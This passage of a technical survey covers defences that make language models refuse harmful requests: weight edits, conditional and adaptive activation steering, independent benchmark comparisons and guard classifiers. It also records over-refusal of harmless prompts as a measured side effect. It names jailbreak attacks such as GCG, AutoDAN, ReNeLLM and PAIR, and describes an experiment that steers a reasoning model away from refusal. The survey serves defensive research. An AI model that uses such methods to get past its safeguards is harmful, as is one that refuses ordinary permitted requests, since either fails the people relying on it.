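ROSI pushes along one direction through every matrix that writes to the stream. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use steering vectors to decide which components deserve an edit. A component is either the output matrix of one attention head, several of which work side by side in each attention block, or the output weights of one MLP neuron. For each attention and MLP block, they compute a vector *v*, the difference between the block's average output when the model refuses and when it complies. A component with weights *W* then receives the edit

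$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat{v}\, \hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\|W^{\top}v\|},$$

where *v̂* is *v* scaled to length one. For an input *x*, the push along *v̂* is λ(*v*·*Wx*)/‖*W*ᵀ*v*‖, which is proportional to what the component already wrote along *v*. The edit thus amplifies the component's own contribution to refusal, whereas ROSI's push depends on an average of output coordinates. With a positive λ, the push is negative only for inputs on which the component was already writing against refusal.

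The size of λ depends on an importance score *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's average output:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\eta,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}.$$

The settings ρ and η control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and η = 0.8, the cut-off ρη is 0.16. A component with *g* = 0.20 gets λ = 1, one with *g* = 0.10 gets no edit, and one with *g* = −0.18 gets λ = −0.5. The negative value weakens a component that usually writes against refusal. No step needs gradient training, and Sun and colleagues report that the search for good settings takes minutes per model.

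They tested the method under two automated attacks that append adversarial text to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 49.9% of the attacked requests before the edit and 88.2% after it. Its average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that safety-trained models often refuse, rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. With ordinary steering at one strength, the model refused fewer attacked requests (80.1%) and more of the harmless prompts (76.0%).

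The loss of accuracy varied widely between models, so a defender can't use a good result on one model to predict the loss on another. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, refusal under attack rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy on school mathematics dropped from 48.3% to 26.9%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, refusal rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and average accuracy barely changed.

Sun and colleagues also removed the cut-off, so that every component was edited. Llama-2-7B-Chat then refused almost none of the attacked requests, and its average accuracy fell to 6.3%. Their method therefore needs the cut-off, but ROSI changes every writing matrix and does little damage to general ability. The total size of the change probably matters as well as its spread.

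Another way to choose where to edit is to estimate which parts of the model cause refusal. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) run a model twice on the same harmful prompt, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. For each MLP channel, which corresponds to one column of *W*_out, they estimate how much the next-token prediction in the first run would change if the channel took its value from the second. They call the top 15% or 20% of channels the circuit, which typically contains under 5% of the parameters.

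They then fine-tune two copies of the model, one on refusals (θ⁺) and one on compliant answers (θ⁻), and let only the circuit's weights change. The edited model is

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-}),$$

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. Any change that the two copies share cancels in the subtraction. Kasliwal and colleagues made separate edits for crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content in six Llama and Gemma models. The results for crime in Llama-3.1-8B show what choosing the channels can achieve.

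| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Steering | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Same kind of edit, all MLP channels | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Same kind of edit, circuit only | 83.6% | 2.6% |

The advantage was not consistent. For sexual content, both edits made the same model refuse about 64% of harmful prompts, but it refused 7.2% of harmless ones after the circuit edit and only 3.8% after the unrestricted edit. Kasliwal and colleagues also tried editing the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest. For crime, this raised Gemma-3-4B's refusal of harmful prompts from 34.8% to 79.8%, while the circuit edit raised it to 90.8%. Choosing the right channels therefore often helps, but much of the gain comes from the contrast between the two fine-tuned copies, even when it is applied only to channels that seem unimportant. The researchers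 ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The edits mostly preserved general ability. In the two models examined most closely, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original, though accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by up to 8.5 points. The edits also affected requests outside their target category. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 90% of the health prompts in a separate benchmark, up from 50%. This is useful to a defender who wants more refusal in general, but it makes a policy on one category alone harder to enforce.

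Sun and colleagues found that most of their safety gains came from editing attention heads, and that editing MLP neurons alone achieved little. Kasliwal and colleagues, however, got large gains by editing only MLP weights. Both results can be true if later layers respond to a push towards refusal wherever it comes from.

### Carrying refusal into other languages

A model that refuses a request in English may answer it in Bengali, because most safety data is in English. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, try to close this gap without collecting refusals in every language. They look for "safety neurons", MLP neurons whose activations differ clearly between harmful and harmless prompts. Increasing the activations of the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in other languages too, but the size of the reduction varied widely between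 languages. The safety neurons they found for less common languages overlapped less with the English ones, which may explain why.

Their edit changes the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful prompt in another language produces activations like those of its English counterpart. Let the rows of *X*_low be the inputs for harmful prompts in the other languages, and let *D* be the change in activation needed to match English. The rows of *X*_safe are the inputs for harmless prompts. The edit Δ*W* minimises

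$$\|X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D\|_F^2 + \gamma\,\|X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2,$$

with a limit on its rank. The first term is the remaining gap to English, the second penalises changes on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The solution takes a single calculation, with no training loop.

A case with one input feature and one neuron shows the compromise. Suppose the feature is 2 for a harmful prompt and 1 for a harmless one, the gap *D* is 3, and γ and λ are both 1. The best edit is then (2 × 3)/(2² + 1² + 1) = 1. It moves the harmful activation by 2, leaving a third of the gap, and moves the harmless activation by 1. If the feature were 0 for the harmless prompt, the best edit would be 1.2, which would move the harmful activation by 2.4 and leave the harmless one unchanged. The method therefore works best when harmful and harmless prompts depend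 on different features.

Liang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models on 313 harmful requests, translated into seven languages besides English. Editing Qwen2.5-7B reduced unsafe answers from 39 to 9 in Japanese, from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 48 to 24 in Hebrew. But in both Llama models, unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly, from 109 to 115 in the smaller model and from 39 to 46 in the larger. Some of the small Qwen models also lost general ability. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on multilingual mathematics fell from 27.5% to 25.1%. The tests did not measure whether the edited models also refused more harmless questions in these languages.

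The edit usually still helped after MPO, a training method that brings a model's safety preferences in other languages closer to those in English. After MPO, Qwen2.5-7B gave 25 unsafe answers in Bengali, and 11 with the edit added. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the number went from 54 to 56.

### Where editing becomes training

Editing and training overlap. Liang and colleagues' method fits its edit to example prompts, as training does, but in one calculation. The circuit-restricted edit is closer to training because it requires fine-tuning two copies of the model before combining their weights.

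*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find MLP neurons whose activations indicate a harmful prompt. It groups the neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one shared weight change for each group, with everything else frozen. The training is ordinary supervised safety tuning, with five passes over 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests paired with helpful answers. After training, *NeST* adds the changes to the original weights, so the finished model has the same structure and takes the same compute to run as before, just like a model edited with ROSI.

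NeST reduced the average attack success rate across ten text-only models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reduced it to 1.0%, but changed 7.6 billion parameters on average, while NeST trained only 0.4 million. Behrouzi and colleagues trained only on plain requests, but the harmful ones came from the same collection as the test jailbreaks, WildJailbreak, so the result may overstate how well NeST works against other jailbreaks.

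ROSI and NeST can also be roughly compared on WildJailbreak. On Qwen2.5-7B, 36.7% of the attacks still succeeded after ROSI and 0.6% after NeST. The comparison is only rough because the two teams used different judges and reported different success rates for the undefended model (90.7% and 69.4%). Still, a gap this large suggests that training on thousands of refusals achieves something that amplifying an existing direction does not. ROSI's advantage is that it needs far less data.

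Behrouzi and colleagues also applied NeST to ten models that other developers had fine-tuned for tasks such as medical consultation and programming. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. They reused the neurons and groups identified in each original model but trained new weight changes for each fine-tuned version. The neurons and groups therefore remained useful after fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test whether the original models' weight changes would also work in the fine-tuned versions.

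### One edit or a cost on every request

Steering and weight editing can push a model in the same direction, but steering has to be repeated for every request. The extra step is hard to fit into fast inference software, which is designed to run a fixed sequence of operations, though adding a vector takes little arithmetic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that more engineering can reduce this problem. An edited model needs no extra step, and Kasliwal and colleagues say it runs at the same speed as the original.

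An edit takes less computation overall than steering if the model serves enough requests to make up for the work of creating the edit. If creating it takes as much computation as 100,000 answers, and steering would add 1% to the computation for each answer, the two break even after ten million answers. ROSI would break even much sooner, because computing its direction takes only one pass over 100 prompts, plus some testing to choose the layer and strength. Kasliwal and colleagues estimate that even their method, which requires a search for a circuit and two rounds of fine-tuning, breaks even within days in a large service.

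In *Safety Arithmetic*, a forerunner of these methods, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) combine fine-tuning with extra computation at run time. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtract the original weights to get a "harm vector". From the model they want to protect, they subtract a multiple of the 10% of the vector's entries with the largest magnitude. Whenever the model runs, they also add a steering vector at every layer, computed from about 30 questions with safe and unsafe answers. They call the method training-free, although the harm vector comes from fine-tuning.

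On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 19.8% without a defence. The weight edit alone reduced it to 12.9%, steering alone to 14.6% and the two together to 6.2%, so adding steering to the edit clearly helped in this model, though steering requires extra computation each time the model runs. Subtracting the whole harm vector instead of only its largest entries raised the rate to 21.7%. The combined method lowered MMLU accuracy from 46.9% to 45.6%. It also reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 17.8% to 8.7%, so the model did not become safer just by refusing more prompts of every kind. In Mistral-7B, refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly.

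Permanent edits are also less flexible than steering, which an operator can adjust between requests or switch off for a user with a legitimate need. With edits, each policy needs its own version of the weights or a way to combine several edits. Kasliwal and colleagues merged their edits for sexual and health content in Gemma-3-4B. The merged model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with about 6% for each edit alone, but its refusal of harmful health prompts fell from 53.0% to 39.6%. Operators would therefore have to test each combination of edits, because the results for the separate edits do not predict how the combination will behave.

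## How can steering make a model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones?

Plain activation steering adds the same vector to the model's activations on every request. The defender computes a refusal direction *r*, usually by difference in means, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream *h* at one or more layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda r.$$

Adding a steering vector can stop nearly every jailbreak in a test, but steering strongly enough to do so usually makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Most later methods keep the vector but change when or how strongly they apply it.

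### Why a constant push causes over-refusal

Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 5. It refuses a plain harmful request, which has a component of 7.8, and answers a harmless one, which has a component of 2.8. A jailbreak disguises the harmful request and lowers its component to 2.5, so the model answers it. If steering adds 3 to every component, the jailbreak rises to 5.5 and the harmless request to 5.8, so the model refuses both. Any constant large enough to make the model refuse this jailbreak will also make it refuse the harmless request, because the harmless request starts closer to the threshold.

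*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in real models. With plain steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both resisted every jailbreak in the test. However, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Qwen still answered 71.6% of them, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 1%, so a test of over-refusal alone would have missed most of the damage.

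The prompt's content has little influence on what the steering vector does inside the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of refusal steering through three models with two to eight billion parameters. An attention block computes scores, which set how much each token draws from each earlier token, and values, which are the information it draws. When they froze the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so the vector must act mainly through the values and the MLPs.

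Simple arithmetic partly explains this. Leaving aside a normalisation step, an attention head's output for token *i* is a weighted sum Σ*ⱼ* *aᵢⱼVhⱼ*, where the weights *aᵢⱼ* sum to 1 and *V* is a fixed matrix. If every *hⱼ* gains λ*r*, the output gains λ*Vr*, whatever the weights are. Steering therefore adds much the same vector for a question about wrapping presents as for one about bombs.

The effect depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusal directions raised refusal of otherwise accepted prompts most in Llama models, moderately in Qwen models and least in Gemma models. Defenders therefore have to tune λ for each model.

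### Acting only on some prompts

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method known as CAST, which applies the push only when a prompt's activations match a condition. It needs a second vector *c*, the condition vector, computed from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The rule is

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta\,\big]\, r.$$

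Here proj*_c* *h* is the part of *h* that lies along *c*, and sim is cosine similarity. The bracket equals 1 when the similarity exceeds the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The method checks the condition at one layer and adds the push at later ones. The defender searches for the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless examples.

For instance, let *c* be (0, 1) and θ be 0.5. An activation of (4, 3) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, so CAST steers it at full strength. An activation of (4, 2) has a similarity of about 0.45, so CAST leaves it unchanged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a model with plain steering refused to name two countries that use the euro, while the same model with CAST named them.

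CAST works only as well as its condition separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and this separation has proved fragile outside the examples used to set the condition. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, accuracy on mathematics fell to zero in all of them. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *ALTSTEER*, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. For the Llama model, the search had chosen a threshold of 0.25 at layer 13, which many mathematics questions exceeded. These questions are harmless but look unlike the harmless prompts used in the search.

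CAST can also miss harmful requests. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B against ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a harmful request inside another task, such as improving a piece of code. CAST stopped 1% of these attacks. When Sheng and colleagues tested the same model against the same type of attack, CAST stopped all of the attacks. Without a defence, the model resisted only 3% or 4% in either test, so the difference probably comes from how each team set CAST's condition. Both teams were presenting a rival method and had little reason to look for the best settings for CAST.

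### Setting the strength for each prompt

Zhao and colleagues' AdaSteer replaces the on-off condition with a steering strength that varies by prompt. It computes two directions by difference in means. The rejection direction *d*_R points from harmful prompts the model answered towards harmful prompts it refused. The harmfulness direction *d*_H points from harmful prompts the model answered towards harmless prompts it answered, so despite its name, a larger value along it means a more harmless prompt.

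Both measurements start from μ, the mean activation for harmful prompts that the model answered. A prompt's position along each direction is

$$p_R = (h-\mu)\cdot d_R, \qquad p_H = (h-\mu)\cdot d_H.$$

Two straight lines turn these positions into strengths, λ_r = *w*_r*p*_R + *b*_r and λ_c = *w*_c*p*_H + *b*_c. To fit the first line, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answered and recorded how much steering each needed before the model refused. Prompts further from refusal needed more. For the second line, they took harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much steering in the other direction restored an answer. They then adjusted both lines on a small set of jailbreaks that did not overlap with the test set. The steered activation is

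$$h' = h + \lambda_r d_R + \lambda_c v_H, \qquad v_H = (d_R \cdot d_H)\, d_R.$$

By this formula, *v*_H is a multiple of *d*_R, so both terms move the activation along the same line. Harmless prompts lie on the compliant side of μ along that line, so *d*_R · *d*_H is negative and a positive λ_c pushes the activation away from refusal. The harmfulness direction affects how far the activation moves along the line.

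The average values for Llama-3.1-8B show why one measurement would not be enough. AutoDAN and GCG are automated attacks that search for wording to get past a model's refusals, and AlpacaEval is a set of ordinary instructions.

| Prompts | *p*_R | Push towards refusal, λ_r | *p*_H | Push towards compliance, λ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN attacks | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG attacks | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
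| XSTest, harmless | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |
| AlpacaEval | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

GCG attacks and harmless prompts receive nearly the same push towards refusal, but the second strength is close to zero for the attacks and cancels much of the push for the harmless prompts.

Zhao and colleagues tested AdaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against seven types of attack, including AutoDAN, GCG, ReNeLLM, role-play, ciphers and translation into less common languages. AdaSteer raised the average share of attacks stopped from 41.4% to 91.7% in Qwen, from 30.3% to 85.9% in Gemma, and to 91.9% in Llama. On two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the share answered fell from 95.0% to 91.1% in Qwen and rose in the other two models. Without the compliance term, Llama stopped almost as many attacks but answered only 74.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 97.8% with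 the full method.

These tests did not include mathematics. Kwon and colleagues later found that AdaSteer reduced accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 74.6% to 71.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 82.9% to 7.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. With AdaSteer, the Qwen model also refused 71% of plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, down from 95% without it. A line fitted to one set of prompts can give the wrong steering strength, or even the wrong sign, for other kinds of prompts.

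### A push that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, computes the push from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda D h.$$

The matrix *D* should satisfy *Dh* ≈ 0 for harmless prompts and *Dh* ≈ *r* for harmful ones. To meet the first requirement, the method collects the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix *H_b*. It then computes the eigenvectors of *H_bH_b*ᵀ and keeps those with the smallest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix *U*. The harmless activations have almost no component in these directions, which form the null space of *H_b*. The projection *P* = *UU*ᵀ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this null space.

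They set *D* = *MP*, so that *D* responds only to what the projection leaves. If *H_m* holds the activations of harmful prompts and every column of *R* is a copy of *r*, the matrix *M* minimises

$$\|MPH_m - R\|_F^2 + \kappa\|MP\|_F^2.$$

The first term pushes the matrix towards producing a full refusal vector on harmful prompts, and the second, weighted by κ, keeps the matrix small. The solution can be calculated directly, without gradient training. Liang and colleagues use a similar objective for their multilingual weight edit, but theirs penalises changes on harmless prompts, while AlphaSteer rules out such changes wherever harmless activations have no component in the null space.

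A two-dimensional case shows how this works. Suppose all the harmless activations lie along the first axis, for example (3, 0) and (5, 0). The null space is then the second axis, and the projection keeps only the second component. Let the harmful prompts have the activation (4, 2) and let *r* be (1, 3). With κ = 0, the solution is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The harmful activation gives *D*(4, 2) = (1, 3), the whole refusal vector, and the harmless activation (5, 0) gives (0, 0). A new harmless prompt with the activation (4, 0.4) gets (0.2, 0.6), a fifth of the refusal vector. The model may still answer it, depending on λ and on how close the model already was to refusing. A jailbreak with the same activation would also get only a fifth of the refusal vector. Raising κ generally weakens the steering. With one harmful example and κ = 1, the harmful activation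 would get 80% of *r*.

Activations from a large and varied set of harmless prompts have some component in almost every direction, so an exact null space seldom exists. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection for harmless prompts approximate. The protection also depends on how well the collected prompts represent what users will ask.

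The AlphaSteer paper tested its method on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven types of attack, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The attacks were mostly those used to test AdaSteer, but PAIR replaced translation. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request until the attack succeeds.

| Model | Defence | Attacks stopped | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
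| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 80.6% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 67.3% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CAST | 73.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

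AlphaSteer kept almost all of plain steering's protection, with only small measured side effects. It did worst against cipher attacks on the Llama model, stopping 63% of them. Sheng and colleagues did not compare it with AdaSteer, and they note that its effect on reasoning models and larger models is unknown.

### What independent tests found

The harmless prompts in XSTest and GSM8K bear little resemblance to any particular jailbreak. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) instead looked for side effects on prompts that closely resemble the attacks a defence should stop. They ran 15,314 harmful prompts on eight open models and, for each model, kept 50 prompts that had produced clearly usable harmful answers. For each of these, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept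 the structure of the original request but had an innocent purpose, and the other five reused its harmful words in an innocent question.

They tuned plain steering, CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer on separate prompts of the same kinds. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts not refused.

| Model | No defence | Plain steering | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
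|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

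In the four smaller models, all three selective methods preserved more harmless answers than plain steering, usually with some loss of protection. None of the three was best in every model. AlphaSteer clearly did best in the Qwen model, but the Gemma model failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts with AlphaSteer, compared with an eighth with AdaSteer. But in Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, plain steering preserved as many harmless answers as CAST and stopped more harmful ones, and AlphaSteer preserved the fewest harmless answers.

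The clearest conflict with a method's own paper concerns AlphaSteer in Llama-3.1-8B. Sheng and colleagues found that the share of XSTest prompts the model answered fell by only 1.2 percentage points with AlphaSteer. In *PatchBench*, the share of harmless prompts it did not refuse fell by 23.3 points. Most of that drop came from prompts with the structure of a harmful request, and little came from prompts with its words. XSTest could easily miss this problem because its prompts typically contain a harmful word, such as "kill", but don't have the layout of a jailbreak. The two teams also used different training prompts, which may account for part of the gap.

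Canesse and colleagues also measured general ability with MMLU. AlphaSteer lowered accuracy by 10.3 points in Mistral-7B and 10.2 in Gemma-3-4B, and AdaSteer lowered it by 11.9 in Mistral-7B. These losses are much larger than the papers introducing the two methods suggest, although those papers used other tests of ability and mostly other models. CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell by 26.3 points. MMLU is therefore a poor substitute for a direct test of over-refusal.

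The figures for harmless prompts may still be too favourable, because they count any response other than a refusal as an answer, even a useless one. The wording of the harmful variants also affects refusal rates. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the variants, the share refused under AlphaSteer in Mistral-7B rose from 73.2% to 82.6%, but the ranking of the methods averaged over the four smaller models stayed the same.

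Plain steering can also do too little. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a refusal vector in four models, using the layer and strength from earlier work. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 67.5% to 75.0% in Mistral-7B, did not change in Llama-2-7B, and fell in two Llama-3.1 models, from 90.5% to 85.5% in the smaller and from 88.0% to 84.0% in the larger. In the smaller Llama-3.1 model, GCG attacks succeeded somewhat less often and AutoDAN attacks somewhat more often. Sheng and colleagues had stopped every attack on that model with plain steering, so the result depends heavily on the vector, the layer and the strength. In *PatchBench*, the best strength ranged from 0.25 for Mistral-7B to 550 for Gemma-3-4B.

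Even this weak steering made the models' answers worse. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates open-ended answers out of ten, fell from 8.18 to 5.59 in Mistral-7B and from 7.50 to 6.81 in Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU accuracy was identical to three decimal places in three of the four models, so anyone relying on it alone would have missed the decline. Si and colleagues did not test CAST, AdaSteer or AlphaSteer, so their results do not show whether selective steering avoids this loss of quality.

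### Why reasoning models are harder to steer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. This text becomes part of the input for the rest of the output, so it can strengthen or counteract the effect of steering the model's activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this by steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful instructions that it refused without steering. A defender wants the opposite, but the experiment shows how much control a single direction has over refusal.

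Steering only the answer, while keeping the chain of thought that the model had written without steering, made the model comply with at most 39% of the instructions. Removing the chain of thought and applying the same direction raised compliance to 70%, so the original reasoning had apparently helped the model refuse. Letting the model write a new chain of thought under steering raised compliance to 94%.

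Finally, they gave the model the new chain of thought without steering. It still complied with 48% of the instructions, although it had refused all of them with its original reasoning. The text alone therefore produced about half of the effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the chain of thought maintain refusal in this model.

If the same holds for steering towards refusal, a defender should steer from the start of the reasoning, because a chain of thought that already supports compliance could counteract steering that begins only with the answer. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and they used only one model. They suggest that a defence could detect a refusal signal in the activations and then suppress the chain of thought so that it cannot override the signal.

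Attempts to push such models towards refusal have had mixed results. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that steering made a Gemma model refuse about 34% of jailbreaks and GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, refuse 53%. The test of GPT-OSS on harmless prompts did not pass a manual inspection, so it is unclear how much steering increased its refusals of harmless requests. The paper describes these experiments as partial replications and notes that tuning the settings for each model could produce better steering vectors.

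Reasoning also makes refusals harder to count. Yang and colleagues compared two detection methods with human labels on 50 responses and found that phrase matching detected only 36% of this model's refusals, while a Llama Guard classifier detected 84%.

### Steering towards an alternative

When steering works, the model often gives the same short refusal whatever the request. Someone who asks how to get revenge on a colleague might be helped more by a refusal followed by advice on making a complaint. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to produce this kind of answer by using two vectors in sequence.

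ALTSTEER computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal direction at every layer, and steers only if the average is positive. Unlike CAST, it needs no search for a threshold or a layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered steering were harmful, but 23.5% of harmful prompts did not trigger it. Kwon and colleagues accepted these misses to leave harmless prompts alone. GSM8K accuracy barely changed, at 74.3% with ALTSTEER and 74.6% without it.

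The second vector, *v*_alt, represents the difference between a refusal with an explanation and a bare one. To compute it, Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests under two system prompts. One told it to refuse, explain why and suggest a safe alternative, and the other told it only to refuse. They took the difference between the mean activations under the two prompts and removed its component along the refusal direction. The resulting vector should therefore affect the style of the answer more than the decision to refuse.

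The strengths of the two vectors change as the model writes. At token *i* of at most *T*, they are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right).$$

For the Llama model, *T* is 512 and the starting strengths are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By token 128, the refusal strength has halved to 0.75 and the other has risen to 1.5. If the answer reaches 512 tokens, the refusal strength ends at 0 and the other at 2.0. The model therefore starts refusing before the second vector becomes the stronger one.

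On AdvBench, ALTSTEER increased how often Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful request and then offered an alternative, from 12.9% to 79.0% of requests. Qwen2.5-7B already did this for 96.0% of requests, so it had little room to improve and reached 97.7% with ALTSTEER.

The alternatives are not always safe. Across four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of requests for which the Llama model offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that contained harmful content also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered alternatives far more often, the share of all requests that received a harmful alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. The early push towards refusal reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of the alternatives were harmful. With the refusal vector alone, only 5.5% were, but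 the model seldom offered any.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a separate system that rewrites bare refusals may give better answers if a second round of generation is practical. Their main tests also used plain harmful requests, most of which the model already refused. Jailbreaks would be harder for ALTSTEER because they tend to make a harmful prompt's activations resemble those of a harmless one, and ALTSTEER only steers when the activations align with the refusal direction.

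## How do filters and checks during generation stop harmful answers?

Filters block harmful text in the protected model's input or output, whereas steering and weight edits change what the model computes. Filters therefore rely least on how well the model has learned to refuse. Other checks run while the model writes and depend more on the model, for example on its token probabilities, activations or ability to refuse.

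### How developers train a filter

A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. It usually checks the prompt first and, if the prompt passes, then checks the answer. Developers commonly train guards on labelled examples from a fixed list of harms, so a guard can miss a harm that is not on the list. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to live unnoticed in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, did not flag the question because its training covered only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content.

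*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters from a constitution, a set of written rules about which content is permitted and which is forbidden. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without harmlessness training then writes requests and answers for each category. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new threat, the developers change the rules and generate new data.

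The input classifier judges the prompt as a whole. The output classifier has to work while the answer streams to the user, so after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens *t*₁ to *t_T* and a label *y* (1 if harmful), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

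The classifier's training loss has two terms. The first is the ordinary next-token loss, which keeps training stable, and the second penalises a wrong estimate at every position. Training begins with the separate estimate for each token and gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far. If the estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on the highest estimate matches how the service uses the classifier, because the service does not resume an answer after stopping it.

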